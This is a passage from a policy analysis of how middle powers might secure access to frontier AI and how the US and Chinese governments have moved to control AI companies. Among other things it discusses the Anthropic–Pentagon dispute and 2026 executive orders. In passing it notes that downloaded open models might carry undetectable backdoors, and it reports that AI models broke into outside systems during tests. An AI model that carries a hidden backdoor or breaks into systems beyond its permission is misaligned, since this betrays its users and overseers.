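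The coalition might also break up. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Without South Korea, the coalition could not threaten to withhold memory chips. Washington could offer any member new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht proposes that members irrevocably hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. That would make leaving expensive, but a newly elected government might still write off its share rather than keep paying.

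The project would also need AI coding agents, which already do much of the work at the leading companies. Leicht sets aside $3 billion to rent foreign ones for the first 18 months. However, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models, and its competitors may do the same. The project would therefore depend on its rivals' goodwill when it was weakest. Open-weight models could do some of this work. If they let the project improve at 1.5 times the old pace while the leaders improved at twice the old pace, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic, the project would fall behind by another 12 months of old-pace progress after two years.

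Leicht wants to recruit mainly from the leading laboratories because their staff know which methods work. He expects hiring to stop providing this knowledge as companies share secrets with fewer employees and rely more on AI for research. That is a reason to start early, though a government that does so has less evidence that it needs the project.

Time is short for the data centres too. Negele and colleagues report that a new data centre in Europe takes about 48 months on average to get approval, which is the whole length of Leicht's project. He replies that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months in 2022. But that was during an acute energy crisis, and voters may not see a lag in AI models as an emergency.

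oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian foreign policy institute, is more pessimistic than Leicht. It argues that no state except the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer of AI, however much it spends. Even Leicht's project would still depend on American chips.

### What governments are building

No middle power has started anything close to Leicht's project. The EU, British and Emirati figures below date from November 2025.

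| Place | Scale | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | State-supplied chips for three competing teams | General models that approach the frontier |
| Japan | Up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years; 27,500 chips | A model for robots and factories |
| India | More than $10 billion for the chip industry | Local-language models and public services |
| European Union | €7 billion of new public money within a €200 billion plan; about 500,000 chips | Computing capacity |
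| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | Domestic capability short of a frontier model |
| Canada | State backing for the company Cohere | A national developer |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 imported chips a year | Computing capacity and Arabic models |

**South Korea** comes closest to aiming at the frontier. Its government supports several teams and eliminates some at each stage. In August 2026 it kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, 2026). It will choose the final two early in 2027 (박, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, 2026). LG wants to match the world's leading models at the same size, and considers small models inadequate for that (안 and 서, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, 2026). SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters,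 about a quarter as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The teams still have far to go. Government figures in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) show that the four teams then competing averaged 13.05 points out of 15 on a Korean agency's tests, which include Korean language, but only 9.48 out of 25 on the international benchmark. The start-up Motif scored highest on that benchmark, with 11.9, but was the team eliminated. Experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 points, so the contest rewards useful products as well as raw ability. The science ministry will give the remaining teams more of Nvidia's B200 chips. According to *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026), the ministry is also discussing a new kind of support for a top-tier model, which suggests that it does not expect the present scheme to be enough.

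**Japan** has the clearest budget and a narrower goal. It will spend ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on progress, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026). The money supports Noetra, a company owned by SoftBank, Sony, Honda and 41 other firms. *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) reports that Noetra plans to show its first model in fiscal 2026 and finish a computing site near Osaka by 2028. By 2030 it wants a system that can guide robots, factories and vehicles, using data from Japanese manufacturers. The government hopes to have 10 million AI robots at work by 2040, according to *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (CNA, 2026).

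Japan's yearly spending is about a hundredth of what Leicht's project would need, and the country plans to buy fewer than 1% as many chips, though newer ones. Japan could still build a good robot model, because American chatbot companies do not have decades of records from Japanese factories. But that model would not replace a general one if Japan lost access to American AI.

**India**'s largest commitment is to semiconductors. According to the Tony Blair Institute, India keeps control of its digital identity and payment systems, supports models in Indian languages, and works with foreign firms to get chips and computing power. This plan suits a country that wants AI to serve hundreds of millions of people in their own languages, but it does not aim to produce a frontier system.

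**The European Union** mostly plans to build computing capacity. Its planned "gigafactories" would have at least 100,000 advanced chips each, so five would have at least a sixth of Leicht's 3 million. Two separate schemes are called the Frontier AI Initiative. The Commission's version would hold competitions for open models and give the winners free time on public supercomputers. France and Germany announced the other, which explicitly aims at the frontier. Negele and colleagues note that neither had a published budget in November 2025. Leicht complains that the Commission has repeatedly scaled back good ideas of this kind until they were too small to matter.

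Britain has tried to understand frontier AI without building it. Its AI Security Institute tests leading American models, and its Sovereign AI Unit is supposed to strengthen the country's own position. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, reports that the taskforce considered a "BritGPT" but decided it would be a poor use of taxpayers' money.

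Canada backs Cohere, which took over the German developer Aleph Alpha in 2026. Leicht would absorb companies like Cohere and France's Mistral into his project but not build it around them, because they have not come near the frontier and top researchers no longer believe they will.

**The United Arab Emirates** could get closest to Leicht's number of chips. At the maximum rate, it would import 2 million in four years. In return, it has agreed to invest in American data centres on a similar scale, align its security standards with America's and limit its work with China. These terms leave it more dependent on Washington. Its state-backed groups have published open Arabic models such as Falcon and Jais.

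### Fast followers and fallback models

A fast follower costs much less than a frontier laboratory because it can learn from what the leaders have already done. Leicht thinks this approach would fail when a country needed it most, if the United States withheld its best models. The follower could not then study or copy them, and its own weaker model would not be enough against rivals that had the best ones. If the United States kept selling its best models, the country would do better to import them and spend the money on adoption. He adds that a follower would lack the strong internal coding agents that help the leaders pull further ahead.

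He does see some uses for followers. They give secure access to models for work that does not need a frontier model, let firms train a model on secret data, and slightly reduce American companies' bargaining power. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy rather than as a grand national project.

This argument considers only a complete lockout and free access, but the June order was short and partial. *Against Comparative Advantage* treats access as a matter of degree. A supplier could give foreigners slower service, smaller quotas or last year's model, just as partners in the F-35 fighter programme get different levels of access. The essay recommends importing American AI whenever possible and keeping a national model running as an "always-on fallback". A state-backed laboratory, with support from domestic companies, would try to improve on the best open models without competing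 with the closed American ones. Firms and security services could build their own systems on the national model.

A government could instead download a Chinese model for free. The essay objects that such a model might contain a hidden backdoor, which researchers cannot yet reliably detect, and that Alibaba had already kept two of its latest models closed. It expects American open models to stay behind the frontier too, because their developers will not give away models that compete with their own products.

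The essay's historical example is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that the country had no comparative advantage in steelmaking, and a US government bank refused it a loan. South Korea built the steelworks anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank was calling the company, POSCO, the most efficient steel producer in the world. This shows that a country can create an advantage it did not start with. But a government cannot learn from one success how often such attempts fail, and steelmaking changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up.

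The value of a national model as a fallback depends mainly on how much better it is than a model the country could download for free. Suppose a country has annual output of $4 trillion, 30% of which needs imported AI, and a downloaded model could do 70% of that work while a national model could do 80%. In an eighteen-day interruption, the national model would save about $6 billion. A programme with Japan's budget, about $1.2 billion a year, would pay for itself if such an interruption happened once every five years. If only 1% of output needed imported AI, the saving would be $0.2 billion, and the programme would need six interruptions a year to break even.

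Leicht has the better argument about long cut-offs. *Against Comparative Advantage* itself says countries need frontier AI in fields such as national security, where a small gap in ability can leave them exposed. A fallback that trails the closed American models would be weakest in those fields.

### Specialising, aligning, pooling and hedging

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) assumes that middle powers will remain dependent and describes four ways they could get better terms.

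A country can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others cannot do without, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan with the chipmaker TSMC. Chatham House advises countries to concentrate on one or two areas, block foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and trade what they make for long-term access to advanced models. It regards Google's purchase of DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain. But ASML and TSMC took decades to build, and nobody knows which company will hold a similar position in the 2030s.

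Alignment means committing to the United States or China in return for access, security and lower costs. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which had money and energy to bargain with, and recommends written guarantees and enough domestic expertise to leave if the terms get worse. Alignment did not protect America's allies from the June order, which came four months after the paper appeared, though it may help them qualify as "trusted partners".

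Countries that dislike both choices can pool their money and bargain together. They might share data centres, fund a model jointly, as European countries did with Airbus, or agree on common purchasing rules so that suppliers have to take them seriously. Small groups with something in common, such as the Nordic countries, may find this easier than the whole EU. Chatham House does not expect pooling to make Europe a leader in frontier AI, but thinks a bloc is harder to isolate or coerce than a single country.

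Hedging means using several foreign suppliers and building national systems only for defence and essential services. Japan and Singapore have the skills to do this. Hedging costs more because engineers have to make different systems work together. Each supplier's government may also distrust a customer that buys from its rival.

The Tony Blair Institute favours securing access to frontier models over owning them. It wants governments to build enough domestic computing power to run models for critical services, but not to train frontier models. It also wants them to sign multi-year agreements with the leading companies that include guaranteed computing power, stable prices and a promise not to interrupt service. Neighbouring countries could negotiate together. Such contracts would help protect governments against price rises and shortages, but not against a US government order to cut off service.

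A country can combine these approaches, for example by specialising in chip equipment, using it to bargain for access as part of a bloc, and keeping a fallback. Its budget and supply of engineers limit how many it can pursue, and each works badly if the government funds only part of it.

### Europe's position

Negele and colleagues put European models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in late 2025, and list many causes. European start-ups attracted only about 6% of the world's AI start-up funding in the first half of 2024. Industrial electricity in Europe cost more than two and a half times as much as in America in 2023. Europe trains many good researchers, but only about 8% of top AI researchers worked in continental Europe in 2022, and another 8% in Britain. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, had revenue of $30 million in 2024, while OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year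 by June 2025.

European governments also know less than they should about frontier AI. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the initial budget of Britain's institute, and cannot work on defence or national security. EU members must agree unanimously on much of the bloc's budget and taxation, so a single country could delay a large AI project, as Hungary once delayed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine.

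Europe could make better use of its existing chips through distributed training, which lets data centres in different places work together on one model. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) study this approach in *Pooling Europe's compute*. Smaller sites can get electricity more quickly than one giant site, and more countries would benefit from hosting them, but distributed training does not add any chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that at the start of 2026 Europe had computing power equal to about 123,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, while the United States had the equivalent of 1.4 million. By 2030 they expect Europe to have the equivalent of 3.2 million at most, and the United States at least 19.4 million. Since a Blackwell chip does more than twice the work of an H100, Leicht's project alone would need about twice Europe's total for 2030.

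Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months, from someone with high political standing and technical credibility. The report would consider whether Europe needs frontier models, whether it could build them, and which uses of AI require full European control. They do not recommend building a frontier model yet. They argue that Europe may get only a few chances and that an expensive mistake, such as building data centres for a method that becomes obsolete, would be hard to undo. Their precedent is Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, but a year after its publication the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations.

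The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies that should help however AI develops. Its researchers chose them from more than forty by judging each against five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own development. The most urgent are a unified capital market, near-industry pay for government AI experts, zones where data centres get permits quickly, AI-powered cyber defence, protection of open models against misuse, and safety research. A secure sovereign data centre comes next. A "CERN for AI", a joint institution that would train Europe's own models on frontier-scale compute, is only a long-term goal.

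That order makes sense if Europe has time. But the Centre for Future Generations also warns that in a takeoff, Europe could use only what it had already built. A government that expects automated AI research within a few years would therefore have reason to move the joint institution much higher on the list.

### Which beliefs justify which option

A rough calculation shows when a project like Leicht's would be worth its price. Let *p* be the chance of a long cut-off, *n* the number of years it would last, *L* the yearly loss it would cause, *q* the chance that the project succeeds and prevents that loss, and *C* its cost. The project is worth it if:

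*p* × *q* × *L* × *n* > *C*

In the earlier example, where 30% of output needs imported AI and a fallback can do 80% of that work, a cut-off costs 6% of output a year, or $1.5 trillion for the EU, Canada and Australia. If the cut-off would last five years and the project has a one in three chance of succeeding, the chance of a cut-off has to exceed 20% for the project to justify its cost. If only 3% of output needed imported AI, even a certain cut-off would not justify it. Someone who thinks Washington is very likely to cut off access can therefore still reject the project because they doubt that the best AI matters so much.

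| Option | What a government has to believe about AI | What it has to believe about access |
|---|---|---|
| Allied frontier project | A lead of a few months is decisive, or will grow | America may cut off its allies for years |
| Fast follower | Being some months behind does little harm | Imports and free open models are both unreliable, but the frontier stays visible enough to copy |
| Imports with a fallback | The best models are useful, but most services can manage without them for a while | Interruptions will be short or partial |
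| Specialising | The same scarce inputs will stay important for years | Suppliers will trade access for them |
| Aligning | The best models matter a great deal | One great power will keep its promises |
| Pooling | Scale matters more than speed of decision | Suppliers and great powers give better terms to large groups |
| Hedging | Several suppliers' models will remain good enough | Any one supplier may fail, but not all of them at once |

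Governments can start before settling these beliefs. Sites with power, quick permits and a secure data centre would be useful for a fallback, for a local copy of an American model or for a frontier project, and they take years to prepare. Chips lose value quickly, so a government that is unsure could prepare the sites first and buy most of the chips later, though Washington might no longer allow the sale by then.

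## How far governments have moved to control AI companies

The United States and China already have frontier AI companies on their own territory, so they have to decide how far to direct those companies and whether to own them, rather than whether to build a laboratory.

### Predictions from 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that as AI came visibly close to human level, officials would conclude that superintelligence would decide the military balance and that start-ups could not keep its secrets from Chinese spies. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, through something like defence contracting, rather than be seized outright. Their leading researchers would then move to a secure site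 under a government chain of command.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who study AI governance, considered a single government project unlikely. They predicted "soft nationalization", in which a state gradually gains control over companies through rules, contracts, access rights or shares, without taking full ownership. They argued that an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants is very different from wartime nuclear research. Companies such as Google have also closely integrated their AI laboratories with the rest of their business, so the government could not easily buy a laboratory alone. It also would not need to buy one if weaker measures met its security concerns.

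Cheng and Katzke expected national security problems to prompt each new measure, and gave three hypothetical examples. If rivals hired away top researchers, the US government might restrict researchers' travel and post officials inside the laboratories. If China developed swarms of autonomous drones, the US government might demand security clearances and seats on company boards. The government buys a whole company only in the most extreme example, in which a biotech start-up's AI makes bioweapons easy to design.

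In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Its reason was competition with China, so the programme would not have to wait for AI to reach a particular level. The Commission wanted long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. Like Aschenbrenner's project, this would involve looser government control than the original Manhattan Project, which owned its factories, uranium and bombs.

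### The steps between regulation and ownership

A government can gain control over an AI company in roughly six steps.

| Step | What the government gains | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Knowledge of what companies are building | A 2023 requirement, repealed in January 2025 | Companies file public models with the internet regulator |
| Testing before release | A chance to examine a model before the public gets it | Voluntary agreements and the June 2026 order | A compulsory security assessment for public services |
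| Conditions on release | A say in who gets a model, and when | Limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | No public launch without approval; draft export controls |
| Priority use for defence | Assured use on the state's own terms | New contract terms for military AI | A legal duty to assist intelligence work |
| Shares | Part of the profits, and perhaps votes | Talks with OpenAI | State investment; reported plans for more |
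| Ownership | Full control | No leading developer | No leading developer |

The order is approximate. Officials who can delay a release have more control than a government that holds a 5% stake without voting rights. Governments can also skip steps. The US government had dropped its reporting requirement well before it restricted Anthropic's models.

Paul Triolo (2026), in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, expects the United States to move through three stages: visibility into what companies are doing, then conditional permission for some training and releases, then integration with defence work. He thinks Washington would seriously consider a takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. Four things could push it further:

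- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, strategic planning or AI research;
- a major training run or leap in ability that officials learn about too late;
- armed forces that have come to depend on private models;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The third of these had already caused a confrontation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company allowed to run its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

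Then the Pentagon changed its mind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days.

Hegseth made contradictory threats against Anthropic. He could declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which would remove its model Claude from Pentagon systems. Or he could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened to use the law to make Anthropic hand over an unrestricted Claude. Amodei objected that Claude was being described as both a "security risk" and "essential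 to national security", according to the German broadcaster DW.

The Biden administration had used the same law in 2023 only to make developers share safety information. Forcing a company to supply a product it did not want to make would have gone much further. The threat to apply the supply-chain label was also unusual. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune that using it against a domestic company over its principles was "quite escalatory and unprecedented".

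Amodei refused on February 26. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the military already used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. According to Fortune, Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two limits. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement.

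If both sides meant what they said, they agreed about what the military should do but disagreed about who should decide. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit, while Anthropic wanted a limit that would still apply if the law changed or officials interpreted it loosely. Triolo also sees the question of who decides behind the whole dispute, and thinks a government's answer becomes firmer once a model is indispensable. The timing supports this, since the war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline and the targeting system Maven was reportedly running Claude.

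Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic. On March 3 he formally found that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

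On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. CCIA, an association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what can count as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

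The Pentagon did not get the model it had demanded. It won the right to stop using Claude and to bar its contractors from using it in Pentagon work, which is much less than control over the company. Anthropic kept its limits but lost a customer. Other suppliers were watching, however, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic.

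#### The June memorandum

On June 5 the president made the Pentagon's position a rule for every supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system they depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, and must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days.

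The memorandum shows that even a country with all three leading companies can worry about losing access to AI. Like German ministries, American officials wanted a system that nobody outside the government could switch off. They could get it through contract terms, which works when the government is a very large customer and its suppliers are subject to its laws.

The memorandum also directs agencies to buy from several companies, and attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations. Aschenbrenner's project would do almost the opposite by bringing the leading companies together. The memorandum's main policy is to adapt what companies and open-source developers have already made, but agencies may develop AI themselves where commercial products do not suit their security or mission needs. It also calls for a plan for secure government computing sites.

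Washington's break with Anthropic was also incomplete. One part of the military was removing Anthropic's products, but Triolo cites reports from early June that the NSA, also part of the Pentagon, was using the most powerful one, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Triolo also says Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency.

### Early access for the government

The June executive order had a different origin. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release. On May 5 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre made voluntary agreements with several developers to examine their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Triolo reports that the department soon took down a web page about the agreements, and he reads this as a sign of the debate inside the government.

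The White House also hesitated. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it invited AI executives to a late-May signing of an executive order on AI, then abruptly postponed it. The draft would reportedly have given the government 90 days of access to new models. TechTarget noted that the order President Trump signed on June 2 reduced this to 30 days.

The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

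1. The government develops a secret test of how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides how well a model must do to become a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, for example among operators of critical infrastructure.

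The test concerns only hacking, so a model could excel at biology, or match people at most intellectual work, and still not be covered. The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order. Developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and the order provides no new money. The government would also hold sensitive details of many companies' models in one place, which would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

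#### Voluntary in name

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI did not want such vetting to become permanent, according to the political risk firm Stratfor. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, twelve days later, whereas the compulsory suspension of Fable had lasted eighteen days.

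Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the United States now effectively has a licensing system, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, agrees and notes that its writer predicted this when Trump signed the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about individual companies, without clear rules.

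They are right about the incentives, but a licence usually has a published standard and an official who must give reasons for refusing it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not reveal what was in it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Allies that hope to test or rent the best American models need an answer to the second question.

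Cloud companies also have a part in these decisions. Findings from Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, reached the government before the Fable order. Triolo expects companies in that position to become "quasi-regulators", because they can see how customers use a model and can report problems. A government that wants to control an AI company may therefore find the company's cloud provider as useful as its shareholders.

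### Shares for the public

Talk of public ownership of AI companies grew out of arguments about money. In early June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later Trump told reporters about a concept in which "pieces could be given to the American public". Asked about Sanders's plan, he said he and Sanders were not far apart on some economic questions. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year.

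In the version under discussion, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would give Americans part of AI companies' profits. OpenAI had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April. An AI company might well want to give shares away as what Kalash calls "political insurance", because a small public stake could cost it less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up.

The public's income from a stake in an AI company would depend heavily on the size of the stake. If a company worth $1 trillion paid out 3% of its value each year, a 5% stake would bring in $1.5 billion a year, or about $12 for each of America's roughly 130 million households. A 50% stake would bring in about $115 per household. A 5% stake would therefore provide little income, though it would have symbolic value and give the public a claim on future growth.

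The US government already owns shares in other technology companies. It has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to $2 billion of grants for nine quantum-computing companies in return for shares. The chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries would reportedly give the government a stake of about 1%. India may similarly take shares in Sarvam AI, a developer that has used publicly funded computing power.

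No deal with OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have followed. In late July, Kalash still described the 5% as something OpenAI had reportedly discussed, and Sanders's proposal for half has not become law.

A government might also take ownership of an AI company to rescue it rather than to control a dangerous technology, a possibility that the predictions of 2024 largely ignored. The US government took a majority of General Motors in this way in 2009, when the company was bankrupt. Kalash warns that a frontier developer might also fail to become profitable, and wants any public stake to come with a clear refusal of automatic rescue. A government might find it hard to refuse if armed forces and hospitals depended on the company.

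### Bills, an accord and a task force

Congress has written little about nationalization. Triolo found one explicit mention, in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The phrase gives no official the power to take over a company, and Triolo reads it as early contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

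Other proposals concern earlier steps. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before deploying them, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency and security testing. Conner also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set rules for frontier models. He would let a president temporarily restrict a model, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

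In the autumn the president preferred promises. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so Amodei signed four days after his company lost to the Pentagon in court. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

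- controls on models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The auditors report to the company's directors, not to the government. The accord therefore gives Washington no new control, although it could make later laws easier to write. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the official term may now cover simple systems such as spam filters. The order did not change the threshold for any government action.

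On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission shares the leadership, which suggests an interest in both intelligence and consumer protection. The announcement describes nothing like a government laboratory.

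### How China steers companies it does not own

China's government has less reason to take over its AI companies, because it can already tell them what to do. Triolo calls this "state steering". In his account, the state decides who may launch a product, buys much of what companies sell, influences who gets chips and computing power, and passes informal instructions through party channels. Even a founder who is the sole owner of a company needs the state's goodwill to operate it.

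China's most visible means of control is its approval process for public AI services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to Lawfare, more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and products must display their filing numbers.

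This is stricter than anything in the United States, but the same measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they give officials no automatic right to inspect a model that stays inside a laboratory. Other laws partly fill this gap. For example, Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so a Chinese company could hardly refuse such a request the way Amodei refused Hegseth's.

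The Chinese state also influences AI companies through the supply of computing power. Triolo reports that the agency in charge of China's central state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in compute and form industrial groups around AI. The current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing, and national monitoring and allocation of computing capacity. A private developer that relies on this capacity gives the state leverage over its research, even if the state owns no shares in the company.

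When Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged their own laboratories from buying it because they wanted them to buy Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than the Chinese chips available. Lawfare calls this the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI. At the least, Beijing was willing to slow its best developers for the sake of self-reliance.

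China has also drafted export rules that could end its long support for open-weight models, according to the American think tank CNAS. If the rules take effect, foreign governments could lose access to future versions of the free Chinese models that many of them count on as a fallback.

Ownership plays a smaller role. *Trump is Taking a Page Out of China's Sovereign AI Playbook* (Ma, 2026) suggests that American interest in AI shares copies Beijing's long practice of investing state money in strategic technologies. *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) mentions reports that both governments were considering stakes in their leading developers, but sees very different strategies behind them. The American proposals are largely about sharing profits, while Chinese officials have many other ways to influence a company.

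#### What would lead Beijing further

Triolo thinks China is further from formal nationalization than many Americans assume. In its policy documents, the government promises to support private companies, improve researchers' pay and make it easier for them to move between firms and institutes. He infers that officials know they could lose researchers if they took over a laboratory. A 2025 law also reaffirms the place of private firms in the economy, though a government that controls the courts can interpret it as it likes.

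He names five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures:

- an indispensable company resists guidance, especially on military or security matters;
- a model causes a serious safety incident or political unrest;
- a war or acute crisis begins, for example over Taiwan;
- an American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities;
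- developers escape control by using foreign data centres or foreign capital.

Even then, Triolo expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and more party officials inside companies before any seizure. Only one of the five conditions is directly about how capable AI has become, and it refers to American AI.

He also writes that there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American laboratories openly work with the Pentagon. This lack of evidence is hard to rely on, because American companies publish their defence contracts and fight over them in court, and a Chinese company would do neither. Chinese analysts see the Anthropic dispute as proof that the US government will not let a company's values override national security. Each government can use what it believes about the other to justify more control at home.

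### What set off each measure

Governments mostly reacted to something narrower than human-level AI.

| Measure | What set it off |
|---|---|
| Exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems | Military need, and a quarrel over who sets the limits |
| June 2026 executive order | A specific danger: models that find software flaws |
| Order against Fable 5 | A specific danger: a way round the model's safeguards |
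| Proposals for public shares | Domestic politics: who gets the profits |
| White House accord | Domestic politics, and models that broke into outside systems during tests |
| Blackburn's draft bill | General capability: superintelligence |
| Chinese filing rules | Domestic politics: what the public can read |
| Chinese guidance on chips | Dependence on a foreign supplier |

Only Blackburn's draft, which has no legal force, refers to AI's general level. This agrees with the evidence on thresholds, since no official could have identified the day AI became human-level. But the distinction between general level and specific abilities is less clear than it appears in the table, because Mythos is a general model whose skill at hacking came with its skill at programming. A government that acts on one dangerous ability after another may end up controlling every frontier model without having decided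 to.

The motives were also mixed. Conner suspects that the administration's hostility to Anthropic influenced its decisions, although he accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. The Pentagon had good reason to want software that no supplier could restrict, but it could have bought another company's model without labelling Anthropic a risk. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered while the reasons for the Fable order and the text of the framework stay secret.

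### Which predictions have held

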